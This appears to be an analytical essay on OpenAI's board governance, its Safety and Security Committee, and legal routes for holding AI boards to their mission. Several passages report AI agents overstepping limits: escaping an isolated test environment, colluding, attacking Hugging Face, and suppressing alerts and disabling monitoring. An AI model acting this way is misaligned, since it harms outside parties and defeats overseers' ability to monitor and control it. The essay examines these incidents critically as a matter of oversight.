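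Conflicts of interest could easily arise, because people who can assess a frontier model often have professional ties to the industry. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests models for weaknesses and has worked with OpenAI. He should not vote on hiring Gray Swan. But if he also had to sit out every decision on releasing a model that Gray Swan had helped test, the committee would have to make some of these decisions without him when it most needs him.

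Boards can still draw on a conflicted director's expertise by separating advice from voting. The US Internal Revenue Service's sample conflict-of-interest policy for nonprofits lets an interested person give a presentation but requires them to leave before the discussion and vote. For a safety decision, it would be sensible to let the director answer questions too, after disclosing the conflict at the start.

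### Interests that recusal can't remove

Conflict rules for directors don't cover most of the people who prepare a decision. If the leaders who recommend and approve OpenAI's launches own stock, disinterested directors may still receive a recommendation from people who will profit from the release. Bonuses and promotions can also give staff who own no stock a personal interest in the release.

Courts have struggled to decide when personal ties compromise a director's independence. In a 2003 case about Oracle, two Stanford professors on the company's board investigated alleged insider trading by fellow directors. One of the accused also taught at Stanford, and others had links to donations there. A Delaware judge refused to treat the professors as independent, although neither stood to gain any money. A year later, in a case about Martha Stewart's company, the state's supreme court held that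 friendship alone was not enough to disqualify a director. Any stricter rule would be hard to apply, since directors who work together for years usually become friendly.

Directors' concern for their reputations is even harder to regulate. A director who publicly defended the chief executive last year may not want to admit that a safety report misled the board. One who has warned about AI for years may be embarrassed to approve a powerful model, even if the evidence supports release. Nobody would ask either director to recuse themselves for these reasons.

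The OpenAI Foundation has a financial interest that all its directors share. Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group at close to $200 billion in September 2026. The Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over a year, partly on medical research. If a delayed release lowered OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion on paper, 20 times that $1 billion. Even a director with no personal investments would know that the delay might mean less money for curing diseases.

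The Foundation's stock gives it a reason to want what other stockholders want, even though the money would serve its mission, and nobody on its board can recuse themselves from that interest. The temptation is greater if directors think of the Foundation mainly as a charity that gives money away. Taylor, who chairs both boards, called it a "grantmaking organization" when he testified in May 2026.

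The Foundation could reduce the problem by gradually selling shares and investing the money elsewhere. Its Class N stock would keep it in control of OpenAI Group. The Foundation would give up some gains if OpenAI kept growing, but its directors could then delay a model without putting most of the endowment at risk.

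## Can OpenAI's safety committee stop a release?

Formally, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop any release it considers unsafe, and it has delayed several. There is no public case of the committee permanently blocking a model, or of management refusing one of its requests. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company during internal tests, which did not involve a release the committee could stop.

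### From advice to oversight

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on May 28, 2024, six months after the board dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. Altman was one of the four directors who led it, alongside Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Five senior employees were also members, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment, and Paul Nakasone joined in June.

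Altman was therefore helping to advise the board on how closely to supervise his own decisions. This was less odd than it would have been if the group had held a veto instead of only advising. The employees also knew the models far better than any outside director.

When the review finished in September 2024, Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI promised that company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee could also delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. It had already looked at the safety assessment of o1, which OpenAI released that month.

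Removing Altman and the employees made the committee more independent of management, but its members now had to learn about the models from briefings. The announcement also left some doubt about whether the committee could act alone, because it would oversee launches "along with the full board".

OpenAI said at the time that the committee would approve a new, integrated safety framework. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, however, the company's leadership approves changes. The text does not mention approval by the committee, though OpenAI may have been referring to a different document.

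### What the 2025 agreements say

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee stayed with the Foundation, but OpenAI Group releases the models. A committee of one corporation can't normally give orders to the staff of another, even if the first controls the second. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI therefore requires the two organisations to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice", over the company's actions on safety and security.

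The phrase is vague. "Effective" could mean that the right works in practice, or that it only loosely amounts to approval. "Current practice" refers to what the committee was doing before the restructuring, which OpenAI has never described in detail. If executives used to brief the members and go ahead unless somebody objected, the contract might preserve that arrangement.

A separate paragraph says that the committee can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even if the model is below the "High" and "Critical" risk thresholds at which OpenAI's rules would require more protection. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same power and calls the committee "a critical decision maker" on safety.

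The SSC had four members in November 2025, so it could have split evenly over a launch. The outcome would then have depended on whether the contract required the committee's approval for a launch. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. If nobody has left, the committee now has five members and can split evenly only if a member is absent, abstains or is recused.

Under the agreement, OpenAI Group's charter must also require its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The same rule covers SSC members when they act for the committee. A director may not, for example, argue that a small risk is worth taking because a two-month delay would cost $2 billion.

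The duty rules out arguing for a launch just to earn the $2 billion. A director could still argue that the money would pay for safety research, or that the model would help doctors two months sooner, because both arguments are about the mission.

The duty also applies only to questions that somebody has classed as safety or security. Kolter takes a broad view of that category. Interviewed for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), he included chatbots' effects on people's mental health along with cyberattacks, biological weapons and the security of model weights. OpenAI has not published its own definition. Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and the answer would be a good indication of how far the category extends.

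Kolter may attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees. He must receive everything that its directors regularly receive, and any additional information they get about AI safety and security. These rights would have helped with some of the problems of 2023. But if executives leave something out of the directors' papers, Kolter won't see it either.

Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told Route Fifty (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025) that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee, which is a fair reading of the text. Kolter thought that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. That is plausible, because under the memorandum the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases. The main gain was that OpenAI had promised two attorneys general that the committee would keep this authority.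 The company must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to it.

### The documents that would settle it

Three unpublished documents would answer most of the questions about the committee's powers.

| Document | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The Foundation board's written consent of September 15, 2024 | The full list of powers that the board gave the committee |
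| The contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group | Whether a launch has to wait for the committee's approval |
| The support and services agreement | What staff and resources the company must provide |

OpenAI had to give the contract to the California Attorney General promptly, so the state should be able to read it. Not For Private Gain could not confirm from public sources that the contract is in place, but presumes OpenAI complied. The group has asked OpenAI to publish the relevant wording and the written consent.

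It's hard to see how the legitimate reasons for keeping corporate contracts private, such as protecting prices or trade secrets, would apply to a clause on whether five directors must approve a launch. If the clause is as strong as OpenAI's supporters believe, publishing it would also help the company.

### Two formal requests for delay

In the November 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said that on many other occasions its requests for information or more data before its "final review" had also delayed the model, and that there had been no pushback.

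This is the best available evidence that the committee does something. The phrase "final review" suggests that the committee regularly looks at models before launch, which is more than the Preparedness Framework requires. Delays caused by questions may matter as much as formal delays. A director can ask to see a missing test result without accusing anyone of recklessness, and the company can get its launch back on schedule simply by providing it.

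Kolter did not say in his testimony which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether the extra time changed anything. A two-month delay over a dangerous capability would be strong evidence of independence, unlike a routine three-day delay to finish a report. Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and neither minutes nor a second witness's account is public.

It may also matter that he spoke of requesting delays, both in the interview and in court, when the committee can require them under the agreements. Perhaps he was only being polite, since a request from a body that can halt a release is hard to refuse. That would explain the lack of pushback, but so would the committee having asked only for things management was happy to give. A request that executives strongly opposed would show which explanation is right, but there is no public example of one.

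### Who decided on the two Astra models?

OpenAI has described its 2026 decisions on Astra as the company's own. The table lists them separately from actions publicly attributed to the committee.

| Event | Who publicly took the decision | Known part of the SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Delays before May 2026 | SSC, by request | Two formal requests, and other delays caused by its questions |
| Pause of some Astra training and testing, August 2026 | OpenAI | None public |
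| Release of GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | None public |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn 2026 | OpenAI | None public |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | Oversight, according to OpenAI |

The committee may well have reviewed GPT-6 Astra, since skipping the review that Kolter described would have been extraordinary for OpenAI's first Critical model. But there appears to be no published decision, vote or statement by the committee about the release. Christiano joined after the rollout had begun, so he probably had no say in its first stage.

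The committee's judgement should also have counted for more than usual with Astra, because OpenAI had no written standard for the safeguards a Critical model needs. The company had intended to write one before it had such a model, but Not For Private Gain complained that it instead designated Astra as Critical first and improvised the protections. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework and was slowing its training in the meantime, so it knew about the gap. Somebody still had to decide how much protection was enough, and the public record doesn't show whether the committee had any part in that decision.

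OpenAI wrote in November that "we" had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. This could mean that management acted before the committee had to, that management accepted the committee's advice, or that the committee played no part. Executives who expect the committee to object may postpone a launch first, so the committee could look inactive when it was working well. To tell these possibilities apart, an outsider would need to know when the members first saw the test results and when the executives decided to wait.

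### Harm before there was a release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and copied several of its private code repositories. About 1,200 agents that should have been separated had been communicating, and around 700 took part in the attack. The dates below come mostly from Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's technical report and press coverage.

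| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents begin exchanging messages. A team at OpenAI notices that month but doesn't understand the significance. |
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advise that stopping it is "not required". |
| July 4 | Agents crash an internal server, and OpenAI repairs it. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
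| Weekend of July 11 | The agents attack Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

A committee that reviewed only releases could not have prevented the Hugging Face hack, because the damage came from how OpenAI ran and supervised a test. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that the test involved two models, one of which OpenAI had not released. The other was evidently already public, so a decision about its release wouldn't have helped either.

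The committee's authority covered the problem. Under the restructuring agreements, it oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and development includes training and testing. It could have asked for stronger isolation, working monitors or a pause. But it seems to have lacked an occasion to do so, because the briefings OpenAI promised in 2024 were about major releases.

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to know what the committee heard before July 21. OpenAI's staff took about a week to connect the attack on Hugging Face to their models, so the committee could not have known about it during that time. But someone could have told the committee about the earlier warnings. A report on June 27 would have reached it two weeks before the attack, and a report on July 7 would have reached it four days before. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but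 not when its members first learned of the agents' behaviour in May.

Warning the committee might not have changed the outcome. It would have got its information from the same staff who thought that stopping the test wasn't required, and it might have agreed with them. The best argument for telling it anyway is that its members had a different job from the responders, who were dealing with a technical fault in the middle of a testing programme. A director can ask what would happen to outsiders if the explanation were wrong, and whether the test is important enough to run that risk.

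IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to a lawsuit by California, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these self-reported incidents were attacks on other companies. With this many incidents, some filter is necessary, because a committee that had to investigate every one would have little time for anything else and might come to treat new reports as routine.

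It would help to have a rule that OpenAI must always report certain events to the committee's chair within a day. These could include an agent leaving its test environment, gaining access to systems it shouldn't have, or interfering with monitoring. The committee could also set standing conditions for the most dangerous tests, so that it wouldn't need to approve each one. OpenAI may already have rules like these, but if so, they either came after the incident or failed during it.

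OpenAI's newer review, held before employees start using a model, would have come too late to stop the Hugging Face attack, which began inside the sealed-off research environment. At that stage, the environment itself is the public's main protection. A second protection was also missing, since OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors for reading the agents' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

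Some development choices are also hard to undo by the time a model is ready for launch. Not For Private Gain cites a press report that Astra uses a technique that makes it cheaper and more capable but harder to monitor. The group treats this as a rumour. If it's true, a committee that first considered the technique just before release could accept it or ask OpenAI to rebuild much of a model the company had already spent a great deal of money on. Asking the committee when OpenAI was choosing the technique would have been much cheaper.

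Christiano describes the SSC's role as overseeing risk management at OpenAI, which is broader than reviewing launches. He fears a loss of control that would start with AI systems taking over AI research, and he thinks that research could be fully automated in anywhere from several months to several years. This would happen inside the company, possibly with models that OpenAI never planned to sell, so a release decision would come much too late to address the danger.

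### Five part-time members

The hours that the committee's five members work on it aren't public. If each gave it one full day a week, together they would have about as much time as one full-time employee to cover new models, tests, security, incidents and the behaviour of released products.

The committee therefore depends on staff. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. The hires it has announced work on grants and general operations. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that OpenAI Group is the part of the organisation that "ensures safety". But the Foundation is supposed to check whether the company's engineers have built the safeguards properly, and it needs to employ people to do that.

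The agreement with the California Attorney General lets the Foundation's board settle any disagreement with the company about which staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs. So if the committee is short of staff, the company's refusal can't be the whole explanation. The Foundation's directors may not have asked for more, or they may think the committee's members already get enough help. Most of the directors also sit on the company's board, so a large oversight staff would be examining decisions for which they share responsibility.

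Employees on loan from OpenAI would know the systems and could start immediately, but they would be reviewing the work of colleagues who might later decide on their promotions. The Foundation would do better to hire a few people of its own and borrow engineers for particular questions. Even three or four full-time investigators would strengthen the committee, because they could read the incident reports that its members have no time for.

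Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode told O'Brien in November 2025 that he was cautiously optimistic about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff. By September 2026, there was no public sign that the Foundation had enabled it to do so, and Calvin was one of the people behind Not For Private Gain's criticism that month.

The evidence the committee receives may also be unreliable. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the state's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents running inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. If a report shows no alerts, the committee can't tell from the report alone whether nothing happened or nothing was recorded.

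### Do the outside assessors report to the committee?

On November 16, 2026, the day California filed its lawsuit, OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They could in principle give the SSC technical evidence from people who don't work for OpenAI, which is what it most obviously lacks.

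Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's tests for unwanted behaviour. Goodfire will study how models work internally during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

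OpenAI said in an announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that assessors would get some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. OpenAI hoped they would find failures it had not anticipated. This is much more access than outsiders have normally had, and the Apollo study in particular addresses a question that the SSC can't answer by itself.

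Critics compare the arrangement with Altman's pledge in September to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the teams and chooses which employees they can talk to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these terms come from the announcements of OpenAI and the assessors.)

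In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and the studies are worth doing, but they fall well short of the pledge. He notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the largest omission for the SSC, because its job is to oversee those practices. An expert study of whether models deceive people, though valuable, wouldn't show the committee whether a team skipped a required test or ignored an incident.

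The limits on publication are more reasonable than some critics suggest. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that. Transluce can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

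It is unconfirmed whether any of the assessors report to the SSC. OpenAI's announcement includes arrangements for oversight and for resolving disputes, so the assessors may have a way to report to the committee. If they don't, OpenAI should create one. The reasons for hiding trade secrets from the public don't apply to the committee's members, who owe the organisation loyalty and have a right to see safety information. Assessors could send them every report before OpenAI removes anything, along with a list of the documents and interviews the company refused them. The committee could also choose some of the questions the assessors examine, starting with whether OpenAI follows its own rules.

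The earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much work this involves. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Directors who meet a few times a quarter can't do this work themselves, and they should be cautious about conclusions from a visit of a few days.

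Employees also have to feel able to speak freely. OpenAI has recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with that investigation, reportedly over how they shared information with outside collaborators. Whether the dismissals were justified is disputed, and Mowshowitz suggests that they could discourage others from talking to assessors. All three researchers said the new arrangements make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it doesn't want outsiders to find. Dismissed employees have obvious reasons to be angry, but they also know what the company has to hide and where it would be. A private channel from staff to the SSC that bypassed management would partly protect the committee from staff's reluctance to speak.

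### Has OpenAI kept its promises about the committee?

Not For Private Gain reviewed the restructuring agreements clause by clause in September 2026. Although it was written by lawyers and advocates who consider the restructuring a major loss for the public, it rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, citing Kolter's testimony. It presumed compliance on the approval right and on Kolter's access to company meetings. It concluded that OpenAI might be in breach on resources for the Foundation and on the duty to consider only the mission.

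The concern about resources is well founded, although the agreement entitles the Foundation only to what it "reasonably requires", and nobody outside knows what it has requested. The evidence for a possible breach of the mission duty is weaker. It consists of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, but the duty applies to directors and committee members, and staff seem to have made the decisions to continue and resume the tests. An accident might show that the directors failed to supervise the company properly, but not that any of them put revenue ahead of safety.

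OpenAI has responded to criticism of the incident by saying that it has been open about what went wrong. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, cited detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. He added that every major AI laboratory has faced similar problems. Anthropic and Meta did disclose or face reports of comparable breaches that summer, though Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's was the most serious. OpenAI also slowed its own training and published findings that embarrassed it. These facts show how management responded, but very little about the committee.

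OpenAI Group has also promised to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. None had appeared by early September 2026, but Not For Private Gain expected the first one soon because the restructuring would be a year old in late October. OpenAI does not appear to have published it by December, more than a year after the restructuring. The agreement sets no exact date, so a report a few weeks late might not count as a breach.

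Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain how OpenAI kept the SSC informed about safety incidents, how the committee responded, what money and staff it has, and when it has required safety measures or delayed a release. OpenAI could answer most of this without revealing anything about how its models work. A list of the committee's formal requests, with the month, reason and length of each delay, would fit on one page. Kolter has already disclosed under oath that there were two.

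## Who can hold a board to its mission?

OpenAI made its promises about the safety committee to two attorneys general, so they are the obvious people to enforce those promises. Several others could also act if directors approved a release that went against their mission, but a release doesn't need prior approval from any of them. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

| Who | Legal basis | What they can see | What they can do | Speed |
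|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body that appoints the directors | Special voting stock | Mostly what the company tells it | Replace directors | Days |
| State attorneys general | Charity and consumer protection law | Regular meetings, subpoenaed documents | Ask a court for orders and penalties | Usually months |
| Stockholders | Directors' fiduciary duties | Board minutes and papers, on request | Ask a court for an order, or for damages paid to the company | Months or years |
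| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Consumer protection law | Documents it demands | Sue, or settle on conditions | Months or years |
| People a model has harmed | Ordinary injury law | What emerges in the lawsuit | Claim damages | Years |

The body that appoints a company's directors does not need a court or proof of wrongdoing to remove them. The OpenAI Foundation could replace OpenAI Group's directors almost as soon as it decided to, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can generally remove the directors it elects. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board and would be dismissing themselves, and Anthropic's trustees may not hear about a release in time to act.

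### What the attorneys general can see

A charity has no stockholders to defend its purpose, so American law gives that job mainly to state attorneys general. California's charity statute also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, such as OpenAI's nonprofit. In December 2024 the state wrote to OpenAI that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose" and asked what they were worth, according to CalMatters' *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025).

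Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, part of OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring agreements, senior people from OpenAI Group must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. If releases came at random times between quarterly meetings, the next meeting would be more than six weeks away on average.

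The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the Foundation's Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The requirement does not cover model releases, even open-weight releases of the most dangerous models. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the four listed changes, but would presumably have to pay for any expert advice on a release. Delaware's terms are nearly the same, but without the headquarters condition.

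Disputes under the California agreement go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's written consent. A judge could fairly easily decide whether OpenAI had kept a specific promise, such as publishing an annual report. It would be much harder to prove that one release breached a mission as broad as benefiting all of humanity.

Neither attorney general appears to have gone to court to enforce the agreements. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the deal because of evidence from the Musk trial. Not For Private Gain found no public information about how often the required meetings take place or what they cover. OpenAI's first annual report was apparently still missing in December.

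The attorneys general had the most influence while OpenAI needed them not to object to the restructuring. They may regain some of it if OpenAI wants to change the terms before listing on a stock exchange.

### California's lawsuit

California did sue OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, but on other grounds. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office accuses both defendants, the Foundation and OpenAI Group, of unfair competition, partly through misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance.

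These claims are probably easier to prove than a breach of mission. The state can compare what OpenAI told the public about its tests with how OpenAI ran them, without having to show what any director was thinking. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

The case gives some idea of how fast a determined attorney general can move. The agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July. Lecher (2026) reported in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta announced an investigation in September. Bonta served a subpoena around the end of that month and sued on November 16, about four months after the attack, which is quick for a government lawsuit. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the attack and the lawsuit.

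Bonta also had trouble getting information. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with his office and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out.

The state wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, IBTimes UK reported. If each of the roughly 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total about $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted a separate violation for each person misled, as California's supreme court did in a 1973 case about encyclopedia sales. An order setting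 conditions on dangerous tests would probably matter more to directors than either sum. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

Some directors might be sued personally. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, announced a case over ChatGPT against both the company and Sam Altman. Altman is a director as well as chief executive, but the allegations concern how he released and marketed a product, so they may not create much risk for an outside director.

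### What Musk v. Altman left open

Elon Musk's lawsuit could have established how far a court will go to enforce an AI developer's charitable purpose. He accused Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI of "stealing a charity" with Microsoft's help, and wanted the court to undo OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure.

Before the trial, the judge let Musk's case proceed, rejecting OpenAI's argument that he lacked standing (the right to sue) because his donations had passed through an intermediary. That helps large donors, but most people affected by a model have never donated to OpenAI.

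On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding. The court therefore did not decide whether anyone had breached a duty to the charity, and it ordered no remedy. The cut-off dates were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Musk first sued in 2024. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, the court found that he knew, or should have known, about OpenAI's shift towards profit years earlier.

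Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling on such an appeal appears to be public. Unless a higher court revives the case, it will not settle whether OpenAI kept to its mission.

Someone who challenged a release within weeks wouldn't have Musk's problem with deadlines, but might still find the court too slow. Musk asked for a preliminary injunction against the restructuring in November 2024, and the judge refused it in March 2025.

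A director who lost the vote might be better placed than a donor to sue. In 1964 California's supreme court allowed a minority of a charity's trustees to sue the majority. It is less certain that a director of a Delaware nonprofit could rely on that decision, but the director would at least know about the release beforehand.

### Suing the directors of a public benefit corporation

Delaware lets stockholders of a public benefit corporation (PBC) sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

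Anthropic's listing therefore greatly reduced the stake needed to bring such a suit. On the first day of trading, when the company was worth about $2 trillion, a 2% stake would have cost around $40 billion, while $2 million bought about 18,000 shares. OpenAI Group has not listed, so its stockholders need the full 2%, which would be worth roughly $15 billion if the Foundation's 26% is worth close to $200 billion. Microsoft owns enough, but it seems very unlikely to sue OpenAI for releasing a model too early.

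Winning a lawsuit over the balancing duty would be much harder than qualifying to bring one. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that read the safety report, asked some questions and approved the model would nearly always pass. Even if it failed, disinterested directors would usually be protected from paying damages, so the most a stockholder could realistically hope for is an order to change course. There appears to be no published Delaware decision against directors for balancing badly.

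People affected by a model can't use this law unless they also own enough stock. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to someone merely because a decision affects them. Without this limit, directors might face lawsuits both for releasing a frontier model and for delaying it, since such a model affects almost everybody. A hospital that lost its computers to an AI-assisted attack could still sue under ordinary injury law, but only after the attack, and it would have to trace the attack to the model.

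Stockholders might also sue under the balancing duty for a faster release, arguing that the board gave too little weight to profit. The same legal protection would make that suit hard to win, so PBC status protects cautious boards more than it restrains reckless ones.

Stockholders of an ordinary corporation have even less legal power to hold its board to a mission. In 2024 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit by a Meta stockholder who argued that directors should consider the harm Meta did to the wider economy, and therefore to investors' other holdings.

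### The Boeing case and the duty to monitor

Directors can also be liable for failing to find out about a danger. Delaware courts require them to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to their attention, and forbid them from knowingly ignoring its warnings. This duty applies to both PBCs and ordinary corporations. The 2% threshold doesn't apply to suits over this duty, so a small stockholder can bring one.

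Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Pension funds that owned Boeing stock sued its directors, and in September 2021 a Delaware judge allowed the main claims to proceed. According to the plaintiffs, Boeing had no board committee responsible for aircraft safety, the board didn't regularly discuss the subject, and managers chose what safety information to pass on. The directors had also treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem.

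The case settled for $237.5 million before a trial could test these allegations. The pension funds had sued on Boeing's behalf, so the directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, and the crash victims' families had to bring their own claims. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety.

Directors of an AI company who never ask about dangerous models would be in a similar position to Boeing's board. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), so a plaintiff couldn't claim that it had no oversight system at all. But the judge in the Boeing case objected to safety information reaching directors only when managers chose to send it. If OpenAI's staff could decide whether directors saw the warnings before the Hugging Face attack, a plaintiff could make the same argument.

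The duty to monitor is easiest to enforce when the company has broken a law. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit over the hack of the software company SolarWinds, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown that the company broke any cybersecurity law. A suit over a reckless but legal model release might fail for the same reason.

California partly closed this gap in 2025 with SB 53, a law that requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A serious breach is now also a legal problem that directors should watch for. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI complies through its Frontier Governance Framework, which omits several commitments in its Preparedness Framework, including the one to stop development at the Critical level.

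### Auditors and regulators

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported that it is legally unenforceable, although Trump called it morally binding.

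Even if the auditor doesn't have to sign off on a launch, the accord could still affect directors through their duty to monitor. A board committee would help them show that they had a system for learning about dangers, but an auditor's written warning would make it much harder to claim later that they hadn't known. A company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the accord might also face a claim for misleading the public, like California's against OpenAI.

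Illinois law requires audits of AI developers, and a company can't drop a legal duty, as it could a voluntary pledge, when the findings become inconvenient. The audits' value to a board will depend on whether the auditor tests the company's conduct or mainly checks its paperwork, and on whether directors receive the full findings before a launch.

The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents. On October 14 it served civil investigative demands on OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The same website reports that ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI lists its shares. Such inquiries could embarrass a board, but neither the FTC nor the SEC decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

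The European Commission has more direct power under the EU's AI Act. It can order a developer to restrict a general-purpose model in the European market or withdraw it, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026. An order would do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

### Does the threat of liability work beforehand?

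Once weights are published, even a judge who acts within a week is too late, so the usual argument for all these legal routes is that directors who expect a lawsuit will be more careful before they vote. There is decent evidence from other industries that liability has this effect. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied a US Supreme Court decision that gave parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' pollution cleanup costs. The affected subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in reducing pollution.

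Pollution is relatively easy to deter because it happens continuously and investigators can often trace it to a factory. The harm from a published model might be a single disaster years later, and it might be impossible to prove which model the attacker used. The damage could also exceed the developer's entire value, so its owners would not pay for all of it. Directors also usually have insurance, as Boeing's did.

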